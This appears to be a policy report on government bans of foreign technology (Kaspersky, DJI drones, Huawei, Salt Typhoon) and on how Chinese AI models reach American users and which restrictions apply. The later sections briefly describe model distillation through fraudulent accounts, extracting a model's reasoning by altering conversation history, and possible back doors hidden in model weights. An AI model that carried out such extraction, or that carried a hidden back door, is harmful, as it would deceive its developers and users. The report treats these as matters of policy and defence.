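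The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) estimates that the proposal would require 213,987 hours of paperwork a year from 19,894 firms. That total covers Section 889, the Kaspersky ban, the 2018 supply chain law and some new duties to protect sensitive government information, yet it is about an eighth of the present estimate for Section 889 alone. The proposal would remove the form but leave most of the search, because firms would still have to make a reasonable inquiry before they bid and would bear the same legal risk if they got the answer wrong.

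### Kaspersky: easy to replace, harder to find inside other products

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to identify Kaspersky software within 30 days, plan its removal within 60 and begin removing it within 90. Two months later Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the department, told Congress that about 15 per cent of agencies had found the software. They could uninstall it remotely and switch to another antivirus program, often one they already had. Replacing telecom equipment, by contrast, can require engineers to climb masts and can interrupt customers' service.

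Congress then banned Kaspersky products across the government, and the FAR Council added the ban to federal contracts in June 2018. Contractors may not supply Kaspersky products to the government or use them to create what they deliver under a contract. Unlike Section 889, the ban does not disqualify a firm that runs Kaspersky on computers unrelated to its federal work, so the council did not need to ask every contractor about its entire business.

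The Commerce Department's 2024 ban reached far more people, because it stopped sales and updates to private customers. That September, Kaspersky moved its American consumer customers to UltraAV, Pango's antivirus program. Many found that UltraAV had automatically replaced their old program, which alarmed some because they had not agreed to install it. Still, the switch showed how quickly a software vendor can transfer its customers to another company. Windows also comes with a free antivirus program, so a household could replace Kaspersky for free, losing only a few minutes and whatever remained of its subscription.

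Businesses had more to do. If an IT worker paid the council's wage rate spends half an hour on each computer, a firm with 500 computers pays about $23,700 in labour. A central management system would cut this cost sharply. A firm that had built its security monitoring around Kaspersky would also have to retrain staff and set up new alerts.

Kaspersky code inside other companies' products was a harder problem. Antivirus firms license their scanning engines, and ZoneAlarm, a consumer security program from the Israeli company Check Point, used Kaspersky's. A customer's list of installed programs would not have shown Kaspersky's name. The 2017 order did not cover such code. Congress's ban covered any product that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", and the 2024 ban also stopped companies from building Kaspersky software into products for American customers.

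These wider rules leave the search to the product's maker, who knows which engine it licensed. That is cheaper than asking every buyer to investigate, but it works only while the maker still supports the product. An old appliance that no longer gets updates may keep the code for as long as it is in use.

### DJI: easy to find, harder to replace

A police force knows how many drones it has and who made them, but it struggles to find replacements that do the same work at a similar price. DJI's drones combine long flight times, good cameras and simple controls, and they are cheap because the company sells so many.

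In January 2020 the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones, all of them made in China or containing Chinese parts, except for emergencies such as wildfires and search and rescue. The exemption is evidence of the cost, because the department thought that losing the drones in those cases would be worse than the security risk of flying them.

The American Security Drone Act then barred federal agencies from buying drones made by listed foreign companies. Since 22 December 2025, it has also barred contractors from operating these drones in federal contract work, or using federal funds to buy or operate them, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A county that pays for such drones with local taxes can keep flying them, but one that relies on federal grants may have to find other funding or replace its drones.

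Florida went further than the federal government. Under a 2021 law, the state decides which drones public agencies may use, and from April 2023 its police and fire services had to stop flying their DJI drones. The legislature set aside $25 million for replacements. Police officers told state senators that the approved models cost more and were less reliable than the DJI drones. The $25 million is a poor measure of the ban's cost because it leaves out what agencies spent from their own budgets and the flights they could no longer make.

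A hypothetical sheriff's office has ten DJI drones that cost $6,000 each, and the approved equivalent costs $15,000. Replacing all ten would cost $150,000. If the office has only the $60,000 it originally spent, it can buy four drones and would cover fewer searches. An accountant would record no extra spending, although the office would have lost six of its ten drones.

Farmers have even fewer alternatives, because most large crop-spraying drones come from DJI and another Chinese company, XAG, and few American firms make them. A farmer who cannot get one may go back to a tractor or hire an aircraft, but these can be worse for wet fields and small or steep plots. The cost of going without a drone depends as much on the weather and the crop as on its price.

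The FCC's December 2025 listing of foreign-made drones has a slower effect because it exempts models already approved. At first it costs the sheriff's office almost nothing, since the office can replace a broken drone for about $6,000 as long as an older model is on sale. The cost grows as the old models become outdated or unavailable, and American users also miss later improvements. If American manufacturers develop cheaper drones in the meantime, they may prevent much of this cost. Otherwise, the country will face Florida's problem a few years later.

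### Why the costs differ

| | Section 889 equipment | Kaspersky software | DJI drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available, usually dearer | Many, some free | Few at a similar price or quality |
| Finding the product | Hard in shared or leased systems | Easy if installed directly, hard if embedded | Easy |
| Private firms affected | Every direct federal contractor | Federal suppliers from 2018, all American customers from 2024 | Federally funded users, and all buyers of new models |
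| Largest likely cost | Searching and replacing | Staff time | Lost capability |

The cost of searching for a banned product depends on how many firms the government questions, even if hardly any of them have it. Based on the 2026 figures for Section 889, contractors spend about 830 hours on paperwork for every response beyond the yearly declaration, or roughly $78,000 per likely disclosure at the 2020 wage rate. The paperwork may still be worthwhile if it persuades firms to remove equipment beforehand, but far fewer firms would have to answer if the rule covered only those with sensitive contracts.

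Replacement costs depend on how many products are in use and what alternatives are available. The Commerce Department could ban Kaspersky software nationwide at a low cost per user because users could switch to other antivirus products. Florida's drone ban covered only public agencies, but it left some of them unable to do part of their work.

The costs of finding banned products and replacing them need different remedies. A government can make the search easier by asking manufacturers what their products contain, or by asking contractors once a year. Those measures don't help a sheriff who has no suitable drone and needs time, money or an exemption. Even a program that takes minutes to uninstall can become hard to find once other companies have built it into their products.

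## Did the telecom bans make networks safer?

No published evidence shows that a telecom ban has stopped an attack. The largest known break-in at American phone companies, by a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon, exploited flaws in equipment from American suppliers. The better argument for the bans is that a country whose networks rely heavily on one foreign supplier could lose service if that supplier came under sanctions or its home government ordered it to stop supporting them. But a ban leaves operators with fewer suppliers, which creates some of the same risk.

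### Four risks, and what a ban does about each

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, named four risks in the review that led to the British restrictions: dependence on one vendor, equipment faults, functions a vendor plants on purpose, and the access a vendor's engineers have when they maintain a network.

An operator that depends on one vendor is in trouble if the vendor stops supplying parts and updates. A ban ends the dependence on that vendor but can deepen dependence on the others. Capping the vendor's share of the network is cheaper than a ban. In January 2020 the NCSC (2020) advised operators to use a high-risk vendor for at most 35 per cent of their 5G sites and traffic, and never to have two such vendors in one network. For 4G, it expected operators to use two suppliers, each with about half the network.

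Every vendor's equipment has faults that hackers can exploit. A ban replaces Huawei's faults with the new supplier's, so it helps only if the new supplier writes better software or fixes it faster. Whoever made the equipment, operators can also reduce the risk by testing it, installing updates promptly and keeping its controls off the public internet.

A vendor could plant a hidden function, or "back door", that lets its government read traffic or shut equipment down. Banning the vendor prevents it from doing this. Cheaper defences limit what a back door could reach. Operators can keep the vendor out of the network core and watch for equipment that sends data to unexpected places, and users can encrypt what they send. The NCSC noted that government networks could safely run over public networks containing Huawei equipment, because they had their own security and did not rely on the public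 network for protection.

Vendors' engineers often log in remotely to fix faults, and some operators pay a vendor to run part of the network. A ban ends this access. Without a ban, an operator could open a supervised, recorded connection for each job, or train its own staff to do the work. Only a few British operators had Huawei running their networks, and the NCSC told them to be ready to switch to another provider at short notice.

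DCMS concluded in its impact assessment that technical measures could largely manage all these risks except dependence, and it used dependence to justify the new powers. That conclusion assumed that operators would follow the NCSC's limits, because the NCSC thought nothing could make a high-risk vendor safe in the network core. The NCSC also judged the ordinary precautions then in use across the industry "at best only moderately effective".

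The British government's review blamed weak incentives for poor network security. A phone company does not bear the full cost of a breach, and customers rarely choose a network for its security. Operators may therefore not take even cheap measures until a regulator demands them. Britain introduced general security rules for operators in 2022, with fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, a few weeks before it issued the Huawei directions. If British networks have become safer since then, it will be hard to tell which policy was responsible.

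### How American sanctions changed the British advice

In January 2020 the NCSC believed it could manage Huawei's presence outside the core. In July it advised operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment affected by American sanctions. It based this change on a rule that the US Commerce Department had issued in May, not on new evidence of spying.

The United States had restricted Huawei's supplies since 2019, but the first rules mostly covered products with more than 25 per cent American content. Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced many American chips with its own designs. The May 2020 rule extended the restrictions to chips that Huawei had designed, requiring factories anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using American technology to make them.

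The NCSC saw two lawful ways for Huawei to keep supplying new products if the sanctions stayed. Huawei could redesign the products around other companies' chips, but this risked new faults, and the United States could easily block this too. Or it could build a supply chain without American technology, which the NCSC said would normally take decades. Either way, British evaluators would face unfamiliar equipment. Huawei also offered to set aside enough existing stock to meet two British operators' needs for five years.

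The American sanctions disrupted the evaluation of Huawei's equipment. Huawei's British evaluation centre belonged to a company on the sanctions list, so Huawei apparently could not send it affected equipment or designs. Moving the centre into a separate company in November 2020 solved that problem but did not make the redesigned products easier to check.

Within a few months, an ally's decision had made a supplier unreliable. This is an example of dependence risk, although the threat to supply came from Washington, not Beijing.

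The NCSC treated Huawei equipment made before the sanctions differently from newer equipment and continued to oversee it, including 5G equipment. It also considered removing all Huawei equipment from British networks quickly, but concluded that the risks of doing so "far outweighed" those of keeping it. Replacing so much at once would have left operators almost no capacity to defend against other threats, which the NCSC considered more serious.

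Ministers accepted the advice on purchases and also ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G. They gave operators seven years, which avoided the rushed replacement the NCSC had warned against. But the NCSC's published analysis gives reasons not to buy new equipment and offers little support for removing older equipment.

Full fibre was different because Nokia was the only established alternative to Huawei. The NCSC, the government's security adviser, thought an immediate ban would make networks less secure, because relying on Nokia alone would be riskier than using Huawei for a little longer until another supplier could grow.

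### What the British evaluation centre found

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it, but its staff held high-level security clearance and the NCSC decided what they examined. A board chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre's work each year.

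The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in the software that Huawei's fixed-line equipment used to communicate with users. Operators had to take emergency measures, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then required Huawei to rewrite the code. In one case that year, British authorities delayed telling Huawei the full details of a flaw so that operators could protect themselves first.

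The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, and it knew of no case of anyone exploiting them in Britain. But any attacker who discovered them might be able to read traffic or shut down part of a network.

Huawei could repair specific faults when the NCSC pressed it. Many of its products in Britain ran an old operating system that was going out of mainstream support. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and another 35 per cent during 2020. A further 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 per cent to fix. Huawei also fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software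 that year.

The centre would have had trouble finding a well-hidden back door, partly because a deliberate weakness can look like a programmer's mistake. It had 39 staff at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Huawei had supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and the evaluators had to analyse each one separately. They also had to confirm that the source code they read matched the software running on the network, and by the end of 2019 they had done this for only eight versions of Huawei's products.

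The Banbury centre's reports are good evidence that Huawei's engineering was poor. They cannot show that replacing Huawei would give operators better software, because Britain had no comparable centre publishing reports on Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco, the largest American maker of network equipment.

Evaluating a vendor's equipment is much cheaper than removing it. If each of the 39 staff cost £150,000 a year, including premises and equipment (an invented figure), ten years of work would cost £58.5 million, about 3 per cent of the £1.7 billion, before discounting, that DCMS expected its restrictions to cost. But evaluation does not make an operator less dependent on a vendor, and the NCSC doubted that the centre could recruit enough specialists to check Huawei's redesigned products.

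### Allegations of spying, and what governments keep secret

The most specific public allegation against Huawei is a 2021 Bloomberg News report that Australian intelligence officials discovered in 2012 that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian phone company's network. Former officials said that Chinese spies had infiltrated the teams of technicians who maintained the equipment. Huawei denied the allegation. If the account is true, the spies used both planted code and the technicians' maintenance access.

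Other cases are weaker. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-funded headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied technology for the building, but nobody has shown publicly that its equipment copied the data, and both China and the African Union denied the report. In 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that consultants had warned the operator KPN in 2010 that Huawei staff could listen to its customers' calls without KPN's knowledge. KPN said it had found no sign that Huawei staff had taken customer data. Nobody has published technical evidence from any of these cases that outsiders could check.

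Governments may have better evidence than they publish. DCMS published only the unclassified part of its threat assessment. The Banbury centre's oversight board published its full analysis in 2020 and 2021, but the government stopped releasing the board's reports after that, according to Total Telecom, a trade news site.

The American government has also kept secret weaknesses unrelated to Chinese vendors. A 2022 report for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cyber security agency, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. CISA withheld the report for four years, according to lawsuit documents described in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

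### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, American news media reported that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the country's phone companies. The hackers breached at least nine, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Laura Galante, a former American intelligence official, called it the most consequential cyber espionage operation ever against the United States.

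The US National Security Agency (NSA) and 22 other agencies, from 13 countries, published a joint account of the hackers' methods in 2025. The hackers had great success with flaws that were already public, and the agencies had seen no use of "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer. As examples, the agencies listed three flaws in Cisco's network software, one dating from 2018, and one each in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. All three companies are American. Some of the equipment had passwords as weak as "cisco".

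The hackers mainly targeted routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. After breaking into a router, they changed its list of permitted addresses and opened new remote connections so they could return. They then used the router's diagnostic tools to record traffic and capture administrators' logins. In at least one case, the router stored the key protecting those logins in an easily decoded form. With an administrator's login, the hackers could move to other routers, and they entered other companies' networks through trusted links between providers. They hid the stolen data among heavy ordinary traffic.

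Most of the routers the hackers collected traffic from were made by Cisco. The agencies suspected that the hackers might also target equipment from several other companies, including Fortinet, Juniper and Nokia. Nokia is one of the two main alternatives to Huawei. The agencies did not name any Huawei or ZTE product as exploited or as a suspected target.

Huawei equipment could have played a part in some of the breaches, but the documented methods did not require it. Lumen and Windstream, two of the victims, had both applied for federal money to replace listed Chinese equipment, so some of it was in their networks. The agencies also said they lacked important information about how the hackers first got in. Big American carriers such as AT&T and Verizon, however, had a reputation for avoiding Huawei.

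Removing every Huawei device from the United States would not have closed the routes that the agencies described. Britain already had similar evidence. DCMS recorded that the NCSC had seen Russian attacks on British telecom networks in 2017, even though those networks contained no Russian equipment.

Ordinary vigilance made a difference at T-Mobile. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the company spent months searching for suspicious activity before its cybersecurity chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre in Washington state. T-Mobile largely avoided the widespread breach that other carriers suffered.

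Senator Ron Wyden, who pressed CISA to release its 2022 report, argues that publishing it then would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the attack. That is plausible for standards on patching and passwords, but less so for standards on SS7, one of the report's concerns and an old protocol that phone companies use to connect calls and texts between networks. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but he and a second official both said the hackers did not use it to break in.

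### The case for a ban after Salt Typhoon

Supporters of the bans can reply that China's Salt Typhoon hackers had to break in. DCMS argued in 2020 that a state whose companies supply a country's network equipment might not need to mount an attack at all. An operator would trust a vendor's official update and might never notice malicious code in it.

They can also point out that China could use access to networks not only to spy but also to disrupt communications during a war or crisis. Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, placed malicious code in American infrastructure in advance. In testimony published as *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested that Salt Typhoon might have done the same in phone networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following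 US crackdown*, reported new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

Volt Typhoon did not need a Chinese vendor. The US Justice Department said in January 2024 that it had shut down a network of hijacked devices used by the group, and that most of them were outdated Cisco and Netgear routers. A vendor could still do some things that hackers would find difficult, such as refusing to supply parts and repairs or sending a damaging update to all its equipment at once.

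A simple formula shows how the two kinds of protection interact. Let p be the chance that attackers get into a network through ordinary weaknesses over some period, and v the chance that they get in through the vendor. If the two are independent, the chance of a breach is

R = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − v)

A ban reduces v to zero and so lowers R, the chance of a breach, by v × (1 − p). Suppose v is 10 per cent. If p is 60 per cent, the chance of a breach is 64 per cent and a ban lowers it by only four points. Halving p to 30 per cent instead would lower it by 27 points. If p starts at 10 per cent, the chance of a breach is 19 per cent and a ban lowers it by nine points.

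These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. A ban reduces the risk of a breach more in a well-defended network, because attackers there have fewer other ways in. A ban would therefore have helped least at American carriers with unpatched routers and default passwords. The formula treats all breaches as equally harmful, but a government that fears wartime sabotage could reasonably accept a high cost to remove a small chance of it.

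### What the bans left in place

Listed equipment stayed in use for years after governments had judged it dangerous. The American removal law took effect in March 2020, and Level 3, a Lumen subsidiary, has until May 2027 to finish removing its equipment. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Governments would presumably have moved faster if they had expected sabotage soon, though faster removal could itself have caused outages.

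The British rules are strictest where the NCSC thought the risk was greatest.

| Part of the network | British rule for Huawei equipment |
|---|---|
| Sites significant to national security | Remove by 28 January 2023 |
| Network core | Remove by 31 December 2023 |
| 5G | Install nothing new, and remove the rest by the end of 2027 |
| Full fibre | Up to 35 per cent of the access network, with no equipment affected by sanctions |
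| Existing 2G, 3G and 4G | No general removal order |

The UK government set the first four rules in its 2022 directions. In 2020, it had said there was no security reason to remove Huawei equipment already installed in older mobile networks. Operators replaced much of their Huawei 4G equipment anyway, to match their new 5G equipment. But Huawei equipment can legally remain in parts of Britain's mobile and fibre networks after 2027, so removing it completely from 5G would not mean that the country had stopped depending on Huawei.

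American restrictions on Chinese phone companies left a different gap. The FCC denied or revoked permission for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to offer certain telecom services in the United States. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that these orders had not required the three state-owned companies to close all their physical operations, and that the companies had kept or obtained equipment, data centre space and agreements to exchange traffic with other networks.

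*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the networks the telecoms kept appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This matters because the NSA and its partners had warned that the hackers abused direct connections between providers to move stolen data. But internet traffic often crosses several companies' networks, so being on the route shows only that a company had an opportunity to help, not that it did. The committee wrote only that these operations "could have facilitated" the attack.

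According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, the committee relied on subpoenaed company records, eight sworn interviews, routing data and scans of network equipment, and Beijing disputes its findings. Even if the companies played no part in Salt Typhoon, the investigation shows that a government can ban a company's service without removing its equipment.

### Attacks that did not happen

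If no attack comes through a banned vendor's equipment, the public record does not show whether the ban prevented one or the vendor never planned one. Comparing countries with and without bans helps little, because attackers choose targets for their intelligence value and victims may not know they have been hacked. The Salt Typhoon hackers had been active since at least 2021, but the public did not learn about them until 2024.

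So the lack of a proven back door in Huawei equipment is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent belief that there is one, and thinks the public would have learned of it by now with a probability of 30 per cent. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, the belief after hearing nothing is

0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7 per cent

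An analyst who thinks intelligence agencies would almost certainly have found and published any proof should lower the estimate much further. People who disagree about Huawei may therefore be disagreeing about how much governments would reveal.

Governments can directly measure some things, such as the share of a vendor's equipment that operators have removed. This measure should count equipment rather than completed projects, because project completion lagged behind removal in the American programme. It should also record where the equipment is, since a router in the network's core matters far more than a mast in a village.

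A network's exposure depends on when operators remove suspect equipment as well as on the final deadline. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 sites to clear in seven years. One works at a steady pace, so the average site keeps the equipment for three and a half years, a total of 3,500 site-years. The other does nothing for six years and clears its sites evenly over the seventh, a total of 6,500 site-years. Both meet the deadline, but the second has almost twice as much exposure.

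Banning a vendor can replace dependence on it with dependence on the remaining suppliers. Excluding Huawei cut Britain's major suppliers of mobile access equipment from three to two. If suppliers have equal shares in both cases, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, rises from 3,333 to 5,000. The NCSC accepted that the national mobile networks would be less secure and less resilient with only two suppliers between them.

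A trusted vendor's products can still fail by accident. In December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day, and Ericsson traced the fault to an expired certificate in its software. A regulator could publish the share of each national network that depends on its largest supplier, which would make growing dependence on Ericsson or Nokia as visible as dependence on Huawei was.

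The time carriers took to install urgent security updates would have been a better warning of Salt Typhoon than these measures, none of which would have given any warning. By 2021, when the hackers were already active, the 2018 Cisco flaw had been public for about three years.

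## How Chinese AI models reach users, and what has been restricted

Chinese AI models are harder for a government to trace than Huawei equipment because their developers give many of them away. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, so an American company can rely on one without dealing with anyone in China.

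### Six routes from developer to user

The most direct way to use a Chinese AI model is through the developer's own app, such as DeepSeek's chatbot. Businesses more often use the developer's programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. They pay by the token, which is a short word or part of one.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it too. An American cloud company can host it and sell access, or a business can run it on its own machines. Anyone can also train it further on their own data and release the resulting derivative model under a new name. Companies build these models into products, so a customer who books a room or writes code may never deal with the model directly.

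| Route | Who receives the user's text | Who is paid | What a regulator could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer, if the user pays | App-store listing, traffic to the developer's servers |
| Developer's API | The developer | The developer | Payments abroad, traffic to the developer's servers |
| Weights on an American cloud | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The provider's records, if it asks for them |
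| Weights on the user's own machines | Nobody else | Nobody, apart from suppliers of computers and power | Perhaps a record of the download |
| Derivative under another name | Whoever runs it | Whoever sells it | The new name |
| Product built on a model | The product's maker and whoever runs the model | The product's maker | The product, but not necessarily the model |

A government can shut down an app or API by acting against one company, as the Commerce Department did with Kaspersky. But when a model's weights run in the United States, the government has to question cloud providers or the businesses that use the model. Even a record of who downloaded the weights doesn't show what a company did with them.

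Developers may not always let companies run copies of their models for free. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither change would disable a copy that a company already has.

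Further training makes it harder to establish a product's provenance, meaning which model it is built on and who developed that model. By March 2026 people had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Luong. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company, runs a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" to its own standards. Conversely, DeepSeek has released models that it made by further training Meta's American ones. Anyone writing a rule against "Chinese models" has to decide which of these it covers.

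### What American companies told Congress

The two House committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models. In April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. All three supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

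Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Together, the two handle about 120 million tasks a year. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb says its AI work still runs overwhelmingly on American models.

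DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, or groups of related models, in what it called a "non-trivial" way. It counted only families that had cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation, so the full number could be higher.

None of that money went to the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. This use does not appear in spending data, because the payments for servers go to companies that had no part in developing the model. It would also be missing from market research that ranks AI developers by revenue.

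Cursor's customers were buying a model without knowing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, released Composer 2 under its own name in March 2026, having built it on Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a firm using Cursor could have declared in good faith that it used no Chinese AI.

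The US government had a similar surprise. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so they do not show what share of American firms use Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but one download can lead to no use at all or to millions of conversations. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, the three most used in October 2026 were Chinese. Its customers are not typical, because companies with long contracts for American models have less reason to buy there.

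The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. Any such global figure is partly a guess, because nobody can observe all the models running on private servers, but the various counts all show that use of Chinese models has become common.

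### The grounds for restriction

American politicians give several reasons for restricting Chinese models, and most apply to some routes better than to others. The most familiar reason is concern about data. "The U.S. government should not be sending our data to China," Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Users of a Chinese developer's app or API do send it their data, but the committees accept that running the weights on American servers substantially reduces this risk.

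Others worry about the model itself. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, argues that developers could hide back doors in the weights and that audits offer little assurance. The committees' chairmen also object to censorship, citing federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions far more often than American ones did. Both concerns apply wherever the model runs, although retraining a model may change its answers.

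Of the reasons given for restrictions, dependence is the closest to the Huawei case. The committees argue that Beijing is using low prices, state support and open publication to make foreign companies rely on Chinese technology. A phone company needs spare parts and security updates from its supplier, but a company with a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer does. It depends on the developer mainly for new versions.

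The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. These findings are weak evidence of a risk to American users, because an army can download open weights just as Airbnb can, and its choice of a model does not show that the developer has tampered with it.

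### The distillation accusations

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but its own model acquires some of the same abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Chinese developers are accused of distilling American models without permission, using fraudulent accounts and networks that disguised where the requests came from.

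Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused China in April 2026 of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against companies found guilty of theft by distillation. On 8 September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six leading Chinese developers of distillation campaigns and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

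American AI companies can see suspicious patterns in their customers' accounts, so they are well placed to detect distillation, though they also compete with the companies they accuse. The advisory supports the claim that large distillation campaigns took place. The committees also attribute much of China's apparent progress to these campaigns, which is harder to establish because outsiders cannot tell how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. American firms also help Chinese labs openly, and the committees cite a Forbes report that data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling them training data.

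Distillation is an odd reason to restrict users, because how a developer obtained a model's abilities does not in itself make the model more dangerous to the company running it. A Chinese lab that trained its models entirely on its own data would not face this objection but could still hide a back door in them. If Airbnb had to drop Qwen as a punishment for distillation, Alibaba would lose a user but no revenue, since Airbnb pays it nothing. Supporters of such a restriction could answer that widespread American use helps a developer in other ways. Luong describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

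Other responses target the copying itself. In October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stopped users from altering the record of earlier conversation, one way to extract a model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against the extraction of American models on 22 April (CongressDocket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Another bill, which is bipartisan, would have the federal government write guidance for companies on defending against such extraction (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

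### Restrictions in force

The earliest restrictions covered DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Within weeks, Texas, Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for a little over two months. These measures mainly dealt with data sent to the developer. A ban on one company's app would not have covered the Alibaba model on the American regulations website.

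The main American law is Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. It gave the defence secretary 30 days to order the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, from Pentagon systems. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a Pentagon contract. The secretary can grant waivers for research, national security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or critical missions. Section 6604 of the act orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1, a legislation-tracking site.

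The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, limits its automatic ban to DeepSeek, High Flyer and companies with specified ties to High Flyer. For other Chinese developers, the secretary need only consider issuing guidance, and contractors face a ban only if that guidance covers the model they use. Section 1532 therefore does not by itself stop a Pentagon contractor from using Qwen or Kimi. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, defines the banned AI more broadly, to include any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

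Freshfields compares Section 1532 to Section 889, which bars contractors from using Huawei equipment. It expects that contractors will have to certify compliance and will risk a False Claims Act case if they are wrong. But Section 1532 covers only work on the contract, which makes its scope closer to that of the 2018 Kaspersky rule than to Section 889, which covers equipment anywhere in a contractor's business. An engineering firm could, for example, use DeepSeek to write its marketing material and still design a building for the Pentagon.

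Contractors may struggle to tell whether the ban covers a derivative model. It covers any "successor" AI developed by the named companies but does not mention models that others build from theirs. If an American start-up retrains DeepSeek and sells it under its own name, a lawyer could argue that the start-up developed the new model. The Pentagon could reply that most of the model's abilities still came from DeepSeek. A contractor that wants to avoid the argument needs to know where every model it uses came from, including those inside products such as Cursor.

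### Restrictions under discussion

As of early December 2026, no federal law barred private American companies from using Chinese models in their ordinary business. Officials and legislators have proposed several measures to extend the existing restrictions.

| Proposal | Whom it would affect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Referred to a House committee, June 2025 |
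| Senator Cotton's ban | Federal agencies and contractors | Proposed in a letter, July 2026 |
| Entity List action over distillation | Listed developers and firms that export to them | None taken by October 2026 |
| Public disclosure | Companies using Chinese models | Under discussion, November 2026 |
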